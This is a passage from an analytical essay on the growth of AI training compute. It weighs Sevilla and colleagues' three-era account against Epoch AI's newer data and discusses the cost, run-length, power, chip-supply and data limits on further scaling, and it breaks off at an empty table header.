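The large-scale trend starts with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Its first version, AlphaGo Fan, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and took 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. Two months later Microsoft published ResNet-152, an influential image-recognition network that had taken 1.0 × 10^19 FLOP, about one thirty-eighth as much. AlphaGo Lee, the next version, used five times the compute of AlphaGo Fan. In September 2016 Google published GNMT, a translation system that had used more than three times the compute of AlphaGo Lee.

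Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale models by eye, choosing points that seemed to lie above the main trend. They then looked for a rule that would reproduce their selection and settled on a Z-score of at least 0.76. In the earlier example, where neighbouring models average 10^19 FLOP with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, a model would need about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP to qualify.

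The threshold reflects a judgement already made, so it isn't independent evidence for that judgement. It is also not especially high, since about 22% of values in a normal distribution lie above it. In one of the paper's regressions for 2016 to 2022, 20 of 83 models, or 24%, were large-scale. Other tables in the paper list 16 or 19, depending on the dataset version and the exact period.

Sevilla and colleagues named 13 models that they could reasonably have classed as either large-scale or not, including OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, the image generator DALL-E and Google's Switch language model. To see how much this mattered, they lowered the threshold to 0.54, which raised the number of large-scale models from 20 to 32. The doubling time rose from 10.3 to 11.6 months for the large-scale models and from 6.0 to 6.7 months for the rest. So the growth rates depend only a little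 on the threshold, though this test doesn't show whether the large-scale models form a separate trend at all.

The paper's abstract puts the compute of large-scale models at 10 to 100 times that of regular-scale models, while Sevilla and colleagues elsewhere put it at 100 to 1,000 times. The regressions for 2016 to 2022 can explain much of the difference. At the start of that period, the fitted lines are at 3 × 10^18 FLOP for regular-scale models and 3 × 10^21 for large-scale ones, a gap of 1,000 times. By the end, they are at 1 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23, a gap of 60 times. The gap narrows because the compute of regular-scale models grows faster, so a single figure for it is misleading without a date.

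In 2022, "large-scale" described a model's training compute relative to that of other models of its time. Epoch AI's current database applies the term to any model whose training took more than 10^23 FLOP, whatever its date. AlphaGo Fan falls far short of that threshold.

Some of the most important estimates in this group have also changed. Epoch AI earlier described AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two later versions of AlphaGo from 2017, as the first models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, over ten times as much as any previous model. The August 2026 copy of the database lists them at 3.4 × 10^20 and 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, at least 150 times lower. Under the new estimate, AlphaGo Zero used about 1,400 times as much compute as AlexNet, compared with the 300,000 times that OpenAI had calculated.

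The change probably reflects a different way of counting. AlphaGo Zero learned from games it played against itself, and generating those games took far more arithmetic than adjusting the network afterwards. Counting only the adjustments gives roughly the new figure. Neither convention is obviously wrong. With the lower figures, AlphaGo Zero (2017) used less compute than AlphaGo Lee (2016), and the sharpest peak in the early large-scale trend disappears. AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee still used much more compute than most systems of their time.

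### Vision, language and games

Sevilla and colleagues also fitted trends to each domain separately, because models for different tasks use different designs and may gain different amounts from extra compute. These regressions cover 2009 to 2022.

| Domain | Models | Compute at start and end of trend (FLOP) | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 25 | 6 × 10^14 to 6 × 10^21 | 6.0 months | 5.1 to 7.4 |
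| Language | 36 | 1 × 10^17 to 2 × 10^23 | 4.8 months | 4.1 to 6.2 |
| Games | 13 | 4 × 10^17 to 2 × 10^23 | 4.5 months | No consistent trend |
| Other | 19 | 1 × 10^16 to 7 × 10^21 | 6.8 months | 5.8 to 8.2 |

The "Other" category combines domains with fewer than ten models each, including speech, robotics, driving and recommender systems. Training compute for this group grew at about the same rate as for the full dataset.

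Training compute grew steadily for both vision and language models, and the agreement between them is some evidence that the overall trend isn't just an effect of the field moving from one kind of task to another. Compute doubled every 4.8 months for language models and every 6.0 months for vision models. Over ten years, that difference would make compute for language models grow about 32 times as much. But the two intervals overlap, so the data don't firmly establish that it grew faster for language models.

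The 4.5-month doubling time for games is too uncertain to be useful. Its interval runs from −4.1 to 35.5 months, and a negative doubling time means that compute was shrinking. An interval like this arises when some bootstrap samples give a rising line and others a flat or falling one. The data are widely scattered. In 2019, Facebook's poker program Pluribus used 6.6 × 10^16 FLOP and AlphaStar used 1.1 × 10^23, according to Epoch AI, a difference of a factor of about 1.7 million between programs that came out within four months of each other.

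Sevilla and colleagues offered several possible reasons. Their sample of game-playing systems was small and mixed very large projects at big companies with much more modest ones. Different games may also behave like different domains, and researchers may have pushed less consistently for larger systems in games than elsewhere. Because the large-scale trend began with Go programs and later consisted mostly of language models, its slope partly reflects the change from one kind of system to another.

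### What the selection leaves out

Sevilla and colleagues said their dataset was biased in important ways and warned against drawing strong conclusions from it. It draws mainly on academic publications, so it has less on commercial systems whose developers published little. It covers papers in English, which they considered a minor problem because most notable research appears in English. It also favours models they judged notable, which tend to be large and recent.

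The effect of this last bias depends on the period. Less-cited papers usually describe experiments that used less compute, and the old ones are harder to find than the recent ones. A larger dataset would therefore add more low-compute models near the end of the first era than near its beginning, which would slightly lengthen that era's doubling time. If it instead added such papers evenly across the years, the fitted lines would move down without changing slope, and the doubling times would stay the same.

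For recent years, Sevilla and colleagues expected that adding more small experiments would instead shorten the overall doubling time, because the largest models had a longer doubling time than the rest. Both corrections would slightly increase the contrast between the first era and the second, so this bias does not weaken the finding that growth accelerated.

The estimates also had weaknesses. When a paper did not report utilisation, Sevilla and colleagues often assumed 10%, a third of the value that Epoch AI now suggests for large language models. They probably needed this assumption mainly for models trained on GPUs, so an error in it could affect the later trends but have little effect on the first. Even a threefold error would be small compared with the more than millionfold growth they found after 2010.

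They also published the reasoning behind each estimate in the dataset so that others could check it, and reported that few people had suggested corrections. The large revisions to the AlphaGo figures suggest that the small number of corrections was weak evidence of accuracy, at least for systems that generate their own training data.

As of June 2026, only 215 of the 3,545 models in Epoch AI's database dated from before 2010. Epoch AI describes its coverage of those years as sparse, particularly for methods outside deep learning. Many of the early entries also have no compute estimate, including the first support vector machines, a method that competed with neural networks in the 1990s and 2000s. The first era therefore remains the least well documented, and its data mostly cover neural networks.

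## Whether the large-scale era is a separate era

In defining a third era, Sevilla and colleagues claim that the largest models since late 2015 form a separate group, and that this group's training compute grew more slowly than that of other models. If both claims are right, a forecaster should expect the compute used in the largest runs to double every 9.9 months. If neither is right, the 5.7-month doubling time found for the other deep-learning models is the better guide. Over five years, forecasts based on the two rates differ by a factor of about 22.

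Sevilla and colleagues also used the split to explain why earlier studies disagreed. When they announced their results, they advised readers to double the timelines in any analysis that had relied on OpenAI's faster growth rate.

### The conflict between earlier studies

Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI based their 3.4-month doubling time on 15 systems from 2012 to 2018. They picked well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time, so their trend describes the high end of compute use in the field.

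OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute" also described a change around 2016, but explained it mainly by technology. From 2012 to 2014, most of the results it plotted used one to eight GPUs. Over the next two years, large projects used 10 to 100, and adding more GPUs brought diminishing returns. In 2016 and 2017, larger batches, automated searches for better network designs, Google's TPUs and faster connections between chips let some projects use far more hardware at once.

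In 2019, Girish Sastry and colleagues extended the data back to 1959 in an addendum to OpenAI's analysis. They found that compute doubled about every two years until 2012, which agrees well with the first of the three eras. Their estimates for these older systems were meant to be accurate only to an order of magnitude, while those for later systems were meant to be accurate to within a factor of two to three. They also found that "AI winters", periods when interest in the field collapsed, had little effect on how much compute researchers used.

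The disagreement is about the years after 2017. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's dataset and argued that growth had stalled. According to Sevilla and colleagues' summary of his work, GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, a record model in May 2020 would have used about 600 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov's figures imply a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020.

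### One trend or two

Sevilla and colleagues first checked whether their own data would reproduce OpenAI's result. Across their 31 models from AlexNet, in September 2012, to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for Go, chess and shogi, in December 2017, training compute doubled every 3.7 months, so the fast growth OpenAI found was not due to its choice of 15 systems.

They then fitted the same groups of models after AlphaZero. The table gives doubling times in months, with 95% intervals in brackets.

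| Models | September 2012 to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2) | 4.5 (3.3 to 7.1) |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 (3.2 to 7.8) | 4.2 (3.1 to 6.0) |
| Large-scale | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.5), from September 2015 | 8.7 (5.4 to 14.6) |

Sevilla and colleagues offered two readings of these results. Either a single trend slowed somewhat after 2017, or the large-scale models split off in late 2015 while the regular-scale trend continued almost unchanged. Under the second reading, OpenAI found such fast growth because its data ended soon after the first very large models appeared, and those models pulled the end of the trend line upwards.

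They preferred the second reading because Lyzhov had shown that the single trend did not extend past 2017, and because a sharp increase in funding could explain why some models had jumped ahead.

When the data is split, the slowdown still appears, but within the large-scale group. That group's doubling time rises from 3.0 to 8.7 months, and here the two intervals don't overlap. The line fitted to the large-scale models reaches 3 × 10^23 FLOP in December 2017, but the line for the following period starts thirty times lower, at 1 × 10^22, so it is hard to call the two periods one continuous trend.

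The single-trend reading has a similar problem. Its first line ends at 1 × 10^21 FLOP and its second starts at 5 × 10^19. This drop explains why the doubling time for the whole period, 5.7 months, is longer than for either part. The uncertainty intervals for the two parts' doubling times also overlap so much that the growth rate may not have changed.

### Whether the two groups are really distinct

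The split drew objections as soon as the results appeared on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI research. A commenter called StellaAthena found it suspicious because the large-scale group looked like a handful of each year's most expensive models under a new label. StellaAthena also asked why the group left out language models such as Microsoft's Turing-NLG and Google's GShard and Switch, and suspected that a slightly different sample of papers could lead to "wildly divergent conclusions".

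Sevilla replied that it was reasonable to be suspicious and that the selection was "half intuition and half convenience". He stood by the distinction because he thought companies had abruptly raised their budgets for some flagship models around 2016. He wrote that a single trend that grew very fast until 2017 and then slowed was also a fairly reasonable interpretation, but that it explained the jumps around 2016 less well.

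Sevilla and colleagues later added the tests with different Z-score thresholds to their paper. In those tests, the doubling time for the large-scale models stayed between 10.3 and 11.6 months.

These tests don't answer the commenter's main objection, because any widely scattered set of models has an upper part. If the compute of models from about the same date followed a single bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, the models with a Z-score above 0.76 would average about 380 times as much compute as the rest. With a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the ratio would be about 50. The gap between the fitted lines shrank from a factor of 1,000 in 2016 to a factor of 60 in 2022, so for most of the period it was no larger than a single population could produce.

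A gap in training compute between the large-scale models and the others would be better evidence of a split. Sevilla and colleagues listed 13 borderline models, which suggests that there was no such gap.

The argument from funding does not depend on how the points are sorted, but the evidence for it is thin. Sevilla and colleagues cite outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. They treat these as rough and say that, without inside knowledge, it is hard to tell whether such projects were different in kind or continued a trend. In 2018, OpenAI believed that the largest runs used hardware that had cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. That is hard to reconcile with the AlphaGo Zero figure unless the two are based on very different prices.

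The estimates also fall over time. They could mean that DeepMind spent unusually heavily on two games that brought it much publicity, and that the rest of the industry had not moved to a new level of spending.

### What the record-setting models add

Regressions on record-setting models avoid the problem of sorting models into two groups. For 2016 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 8.5 months with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero in the data and 7.5 months without them. (The paper's text instead gives one year for the version with both models, so the first figure needs some caution.)

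Leaving out the two AlphaGo models raises the number of record-setters from seven to nine, because later models no longer have to exceed their compute. A straight line then fits the data much better, accounting for 93% of the variation instead of 66%. With or without the AlphaGo models, the doubling time is close to the 7.2 months for record-setters from 2009 to 2016, so growth in record compute did not clearly slow in the third era.

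Sevilla and colleagues saw a jump in record training compute around September 2015. Their trend line for the earlier record-setting models ends at 3 × 10^18 FLOP in 2016. The line for the later ones starts at least 300 times higher, at 1 × 10^21 or 4 × 10^21 FLOP, depending on how the AlphaGo models are treated.

Most of this step disappears in Epoch AI's newer list of notable models. The table shows most of that list's records from 2013 to 2016.

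| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DistBelief NNLM | January 2013 | 2.6 × 10^18 |
| VGG16 | September 2014 | 1.2 × 10^19 |
| Seq2Seq LSTM | September 2014 | 5.6 × 10^19 |
| SNM-skip | December 2014 | 3.0 × 10^20 |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3.8 × 10^20 |
| AlphaGo Lee | January 2016 | 1.9 × 10^21 |
| GNMT | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10^21 |

Each record-setting model used less than six times as much compute as the previous one. AlphaGo Fan, which marks the start of the third era, used only about a quarter more than SNM-skip, a language model from ten months earlier. Even if SNM-skip is left out, AlphaGo Fan used about seven times as much as the previous record-holder. Records rose very quickly from 2014 to 2016, but late 2015 no longer stands out.

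The newer list also changes Lyzhov's comparison. With Epoch AI's lower estimate for AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 used about 480 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, rather than 1.5 times.

A pause remains, but it comes earlier. From GNMT in September 2016 to Nvidia's Megatron-BERT three years later, the record for training compute rose only about threefold. GNMT's figure is also uncertain. OpenAI multiplied the chip-based estimate by about 32 to allow for the much larger dataset behind the production version, which gave nearly the same result as Epoch AI's estimate. Without that adjustment, AlphaGo Lee would have held the record in September 2016 and the rise over the next three years would have been nearly twelvefold, so one rough assumption about one model can determine whether the period looks like a stall or a moderate slowdown.

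### What larger datasets found

In its 2024 update, Epoch AI had three times as many compute estimates as before. It found that the training compute of notable models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For the months after February 2022 alone, it found growth by a factor of 4.4 a year, but the interval of 1.5 to 11.8 is wide enough to fit either of the 2022 trends. Epoch AI also examined frontier models, recent large language models and the models of leading companies, and found recent growth by a factor of 4 to 5 a year in each case.

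In a more recent analysis of 428 notable models since 2010, Epoch AI gives a headline growth rate for training compute of 4.4 times a year, while its regression table gives 4.7 (90% interval 4.3 to 5.2). Epoch AI doesn't explain the difference, which is too small to affect the argument. In its November 2026 update, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, with a rise of about 10,000 times along the trend among the top five models.

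| Models | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale, late 2015 to 2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| Regular-scale, 2010 to 2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| Notable, 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Notable, since 2010 (428 models) | 4.4× or 4.7× | 5.6 or 5.4 months |
| Frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

The last row is the most relevant to the split because frontier language models succeeded the large-scale group. Their doubling time of 5.2 months is well below the interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months that Sevilla and colleagues gave for large-scale models.

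The groups are defined differently, however. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that was in the top ten by training compute when released. There are always ten such models, whether or not a gap separates them from the rest, so the definition doesn't show whether they follow a trend of their own. The exact cut-off seems to matter little. In a separate study of what drives compute growth, Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference in the slope when it used the top 5, 10 or 15 models.

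Epoch AI's newer rule on training cost also allows recent models to count as notable because they used a lot of compute. Few early models could qualify this way, so the trend for notable models may be slightly too steep. The trend for frontier models depends much less on that rule.

The largest models appeared to grow slowly in 2022, but Sevilla and colleagues warned that this might be noise, since they had so few large models. They also suggested possible causes, including limited budgets, the difficulty of building large clusters and some companies keeping their biggest models secret. Another was the global chip shortage, during which GPUs sold in Germany and Austria for up to three times the recommended price. The fast growth that followed fits noise or a temporary shortage better than a lasting limit on budgets.

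### Testing the 2022 trends on later models

The data for the 2022 regressions ended in February of that year, so later models provide a test of the trends. The large-scale trend then stood at 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Doubling every 9.9 months would have brought it to about 1.4 × 10^25 by July 2025, and doubling every 5.7 months to about 1.2 × 10^26. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released that month, is 5 × 10^26, which is 35 times the first projection and about 4 times the second.

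This comparison is unfair to both projections because it sets a record-breaking run against a line fitted through the middle of a group. Records lie above such a line even when its slope is right, but in that case they should stay above it by roughly the same multiple. The table therefore compares several record-breaking runs with the two projections, using Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 9.9-month projection | Multiple of 5.7-month projection |
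|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 11 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 13 | 4.3 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 35 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 35 | 4.3 |

The gap between the records and the slower projection keeps growing. From GPT-4 onwards, the records stay four to six times above the faster projection. Projecting from PaLM, a Google language model, instead of from the fitted line gives a similar result. Doubling every 9.9 months from PaLM would have reached 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP by July 2025, about a thirteenth of the estimate for Grok 4. Doubling every 5.7 months would have reached 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, within a factor of two of that estimate.

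Errors in the estimates are unlikely to reverse this result. If Grok 4 had used only a third of the estimated compute, it would still be 12 times above the 9.9-month projection from the fitted line. However, the test uses only a handful of models, and the GPT-4 figure in particular is speculative.

OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time is far less accurate. Extending it from OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero would have put the largest training run at about 2 × 10^31 FLOP by July 2025, nearly 50,000 times the estimate for Grok 4. Amodei and Hernandez argued only that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term, and did not forecast that far ahead.

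These comparisons end with Grok 4 in July 2025, so they can't show whether growth has slowed since then. The size of the final training run may also have become a worse measure of what companies spend on compute.

### What remains of the three eras

The change of pace between 2010 and 2012 is well supported, since OpenAI and Sevilla et al. both found it. The growth rate for the deep-learning era has also held up well. When projected from a record model, the trend fitted to data up to early 2022 came within a factor of two of the largest run known more than three years later. OpenAI's faster rate fits the years it covered but predicted later years poorly.

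The evidence doesn't support treating the large-scale era as a separate trend with slower growth. Companies did start to train models with far more compute than most published systems used, but record training compute had already begun to climb steeply in 2014, and compute for the largest models has since grown at least as fast as for the rest. Sevilla and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they were "not confident" in the distinction. "Large-scale era" is still a useful label for the years in which large companies came to pay for the biggest runs, but a forecast for those runs should start from growth of 4 to 5 times a year.

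## What drives the growth and what could stop it

A forecast that starts from growth of 4 to 5 times a year assumes the causes of that growth will continue. A developer can put more compute into a training run by using more chips, buying faster ones or running them for longer. Each of these has a limit, and so does the money to pay for them.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI separated the three causes by fitting individual trends to the number of chips, the length of the run and the speed of each chip for frontier models since 2018. The ranges in the table run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of 500 bootstrap samples.

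| Factor | Growth per year | Range | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50 to 1.91 | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

Because the factors multiply, Epoch AI calculates each one's share of the growth by dividing the logarithm of that factor's growth by the sum of the three logarithms. Better chips accounted for only about a quarter of the growth. The rest came from developers using more chips and running them for longer. Among the five largest models at any time, the number of chips had an even larger share, 48%.

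The three rates multiply to only 3.6, but Epoch AI found that the training compute of these models grew 4.2-fold a year. The difference arises mainly because many models have a compute estimate but no published chip count or training time, so the three trends describe somewhat different sets of models. When Epoch AI used only models for which it knew all three factors, their product grew 4.3-fold a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.2.

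The figure of 5 times a year is for the largest language models since 2020, whose compute has grown faster than that of frontier models in general. Rising utilisation may also contribute to the growth. Among 22 models with known utilisation, it rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but Epoch AI left it out because the sample was small.

After five years at these rates, a training run would use 14 times as many chips, each between five and six times as fast, and would last eight times as long. A run that had taken one month would take eight, and after another five years it would take almost six years, so the growth in run length has to end first.

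### What the growth costs

Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 1.49 times as much performance each year as the year before, according to Epoch AI. For compute to grow 5 times a year, spending must therefore grow about 3.4 times a year (5 ÷ 1.49), which is close to Epoch AI's estimate that training costs are rising 3.5 times a year.

The match holds only when averaged over several years. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending. In a year without such an improvement, five times the compute would cost five times as much.

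The best-documented history of these costs comes from Cottier and colleagues, whose data end in December 2023. Chips keep some of their value after a run, so the researchers charged each run only for the value that its chips lost in the meantime. They assumed that chips lose value at the rate at which newer ones improve in performance per dollar, about 1.38 times a year. Their formula is approximately

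cost of chips ≈ value of one chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32,

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the natural logarithm of 1.38.

The formula gives about $34 million for the 30.84 million chip-hours of Llama 3.1 405B, if each H100 was worth $30,000 when training began. Chips made up 44% of the cost on average in the study, so adding servers, networking and energy would more than double the $34 million.

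Cottier and colleagues repeated the calculation with cloud rental prices. This gave costs about twice as high on average, but they grew at almost the same rate. The researchers expected this method to overstate what large developers pay, because those developers own their chips or negotiate private deals.

| Measure of cost | Models | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost chip value plus energy | 41 | 2.4× | 2.0 to 2.9 |
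| The same, without models trained on Google's TPUs | 22 | 3.0× | 2.4 to 3.7 |
| Cloud rental | 36 | 2.5× | 2.1 to 3.1 |
| Buying the hardware outright | 40 | 2.5× | 2.1 to 3.0 |

Google doesn't sell TPUs to the public the way Nvidia sells GPUs, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what the chips cost to make. The difference between the first two rows shows how much the result depends on those estimates.

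"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" estimates, by its main method, that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra $30 million. Buying the hardware for GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million, 20 times as much. The $40 million figure is better for judging whether a model can pay for itself, while $800 million is closer to what a new competitor would have to raise before starting.

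Both numbers cover only the final run. For four models, the researchers also estimated the cost of the whole project, assuming that experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning brought total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. Research staff costs, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the project cost, computing hardware 47% to 64%, and energy only 2% to 6%.

Cottier and colleagues extended the 2.4-fold annual trend from GPT-4 and projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The same trend gives a little over $500 million for early 2026, close to the estimate of about $500 million that Bengio and colleagues gave for a current frontier run. Growth of 3.5 times a year would have given about $1.5 billion. The older 2.4-fold rate fits better in this one comparison, but the comparison starts from an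 uncertain estimate of GPT-4's cost, and the two sources may not count the same costs.

### How long a run can last

A long run means committing early to chips and methods that soon fall behind. Suppose a developer wants to release a model on a fixed date and starts training *L* years beforehand. A longer run supplies more computing time, in proportion to *L*. But an earlier start means older hardware and algorithms, which reduces the value of each hour by a factor of e^(−*gL*), where *g* is their combined rate of improvement. The developer gets the most from the run by maximising

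*L* × e^(−*gL*),

which happens when *L* = 1/*g*.

Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 each year and hardware price-performance by a factor of 1.35. The combined growth rate *g* is then ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, and the best length for a training run is 0.71 years, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate of 8.6 months. The 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, largely because algorithms could improve by a factor of anywhere from 2 to 6 each year.

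Training runs for the largest language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. On that trend, they would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with an estimated range of August 2025 to September 2029. The limit is not strict. Epoch AI believes developers can add new chips partway through a run, which makes starting early less of a disadvantage than it is in the formula.

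Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a simpler limit of one year, and its central date for reaching that limit is March 2029. It gives two 90% intervals, 2026 to 2036 and February 2028 to November 2030. Only 19 models had known training times, so the wider interval seems safer. Allowing three-year runs would move the date to 2031. With run length growing 1.4 times a year, going from 8.6 months to a year takes about twelve months, so the choice of limit explains about half of the gap between the 2027 and 2029 dates. The rest comes from differences in data and method.

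If runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times (5 ÷ 1.4), and the doubling time would rise from 5.2 to 6.5 months. After three years, the largest run would use 46 times today's compute instead of 125 times. Developers could make up the difference only by expanding their clusters faster or linking more of them together.

### Power

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold each year until 2030, which would lead to a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. It considered power, chip production, data and communication delays, and concluded that a run of that size was likely feasible and that power would probably become the first constraint.

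Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on about 16,000 H100s. Each needed up to 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as energy-efficient by 2030, efficiency to double again with a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW). In 2024, a very large industrial site such as an aluminium smelter drew about 1 GW at most.

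Epoch AI estimated how much power one company could obtain. It projected that US data centres would grow from about 40 GW of capacity to 90 GW by 2030, leaving about 30 GW for AI after other uses. If the leading company had a third of that and devoted 80% of its share to one training run, it could use about 8 GW, spread over several sites. Epoch AI's estimates ranged from 2 to 45 GW.

The 80% assumption looks high. Epoch AI later estimated that AI's power use was split about equally among training, experiments and inference. If a company could spare only a third of its capacity for one run, the 8 GW would fall to a little over 3 GW. Even so, according to a summary of a newer study by Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI, the largest runs of 2030 will likely draw 4 to 16 GW, a range that still includes 8 GW.

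Construction has moved quickly since 2024. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centres are now approaching 1 GW, and developers can build one of that size in about two years. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If the whole site trained one model for nine months at 40% utilisation, it would supply about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, or 28 times the estimate for Grok 4. The 2024 study projected that a 1 GW campus could support a run of about 10^28 FLOP by 2030, so Colossus 2 could do this four years early, though its owner also needs the chips for other work.

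More power is affordable but slow to arrive. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that paying for new gas-fired power plants would raise developers' hardware costs by only about 20%, or 40% by 2030. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build. But in the United States a new plant waited five years on average for a grid connection, a transmission line took about ten years and a transformer could take two. Companies can avoid some of these delays by buying sites that already have a connection or by generating electricity next to the data centre. Power therefore limits how fast clusters can grow more than how large they can eventually become.

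### Chip supply

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need the computing power of almost 20 million H100s. Forecasts in 2024 put Nvidia's H100 shipments for that year at 1.5 to 2 million. Epoch AI expected that the equivalent of about 100 million H100s could go to a single run by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million.

The main bottlenecks were advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory. Making the processors was less of a problem, because two million H100s would have used only about 5% of the suitable production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them.

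*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a commentary published by Second Thoughts in 2026, explains why the supply of AI chips could rise so fast. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games. The factories could switch to new designs fairly easily, so AI companies could take over this capacity. The industry can do this only once, and as AI chips take a larger share of production, further growth depends more on new factories.

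Supply has since grown at close to the top rate Epoch AI projected in 2024. It expected the number of chips to rise 1.3 to 2 times a year. With chips getting 1.4 times as fast each year, that means 1.8 to 2.8 times as much new computing power. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s, as many as forecasts had expected from Nvidia in all of 2024.

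Memory could still limit growth. High-bandwidth memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips in 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Even this growth is too slow to support the current trend indefinitely. If compute for the largest runs grows 5 times a year and the length of those runs grows 1.4 times, the computing power behind each run must grow 3.6 times a year. Total supply grows only 2.5 times a year, so the largest run has to use a bigger share of the world's chips every year. Once runs stop lengthening, that share would have to double annually. The share can still grow, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. But a share that doubles every year rises from 1% to 64% in six years, and no company could sustain that for long while also serving customers.

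### Data and communication delays

In 2024, the largest known training sets contained about 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion, excluding duplicates. Training on all of it would use roughly 30 times as much data. A developer who also made the model 30 times larger, as scaling laws suggested, would need 900 times the compute, or up to 8 × 10^28 FLOP.

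Images, video and audio could add to the supply of training data, while low quality and restricted access could reduce it. Epoch AI estimated that between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens would be usable in 2030, enough for runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Some small models have since trained on more data than scaling laws call for at their size, including Qwen3-8B, whose dataset was more than twice the size of the 2024 record. Training small models this way uses up the web's text without getting much closer to the compute limit. But models can also generate training data, which Epoch AI thought might raise the limit substantially.

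The remaining physical limit is the time chips spend waiting for each other. The parameters change only after each batch, so the computer can't process all the data at once. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns. The number of steps and the minimum time each one takes therefore limit how much training fits into a given period.

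Distance alone is not a serious obstacle to splitting a training run between data centres. Epoch AI considered an extreme case in which data centres across the United States share one run over an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to travel round the loop, and each update needs two trips, so the data centres could make about 240 million updates in 300 days. With 60 million tokens in each batch, the run could process more than 10^16 tokens, enough for about 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

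If the connection has too little bandwidth, sending the updates takes longer than the light delay. With a single high-end network switch from 2024, each exchange for a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about 5 seconds, which would limit the run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Companies can install many switches in parallel, and Epoch AI expected connections by 2030 to allow runs at least ten times as large.

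Moving data within the cluster may limit growth sooner. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, summarises another Epoch AI paper as finding that runs above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, 40 times the compute of Grok 4, become inefficient on current hardware because moving data takes longer than the arithmetic. According to the same summary, delays set a firm limit about a thousand times higher, at around 2 × 10^31 FLOP, and larger batches are one way to postpone the problem.

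The table gives the ranges from Epoch AI's 2024 study. The last column shows when the largest run would pass through each range if compute grew fivefold each year, starting from Grok 4 in July 2025.

| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) | Years in which the trend would cross the range |
|---|---|---|
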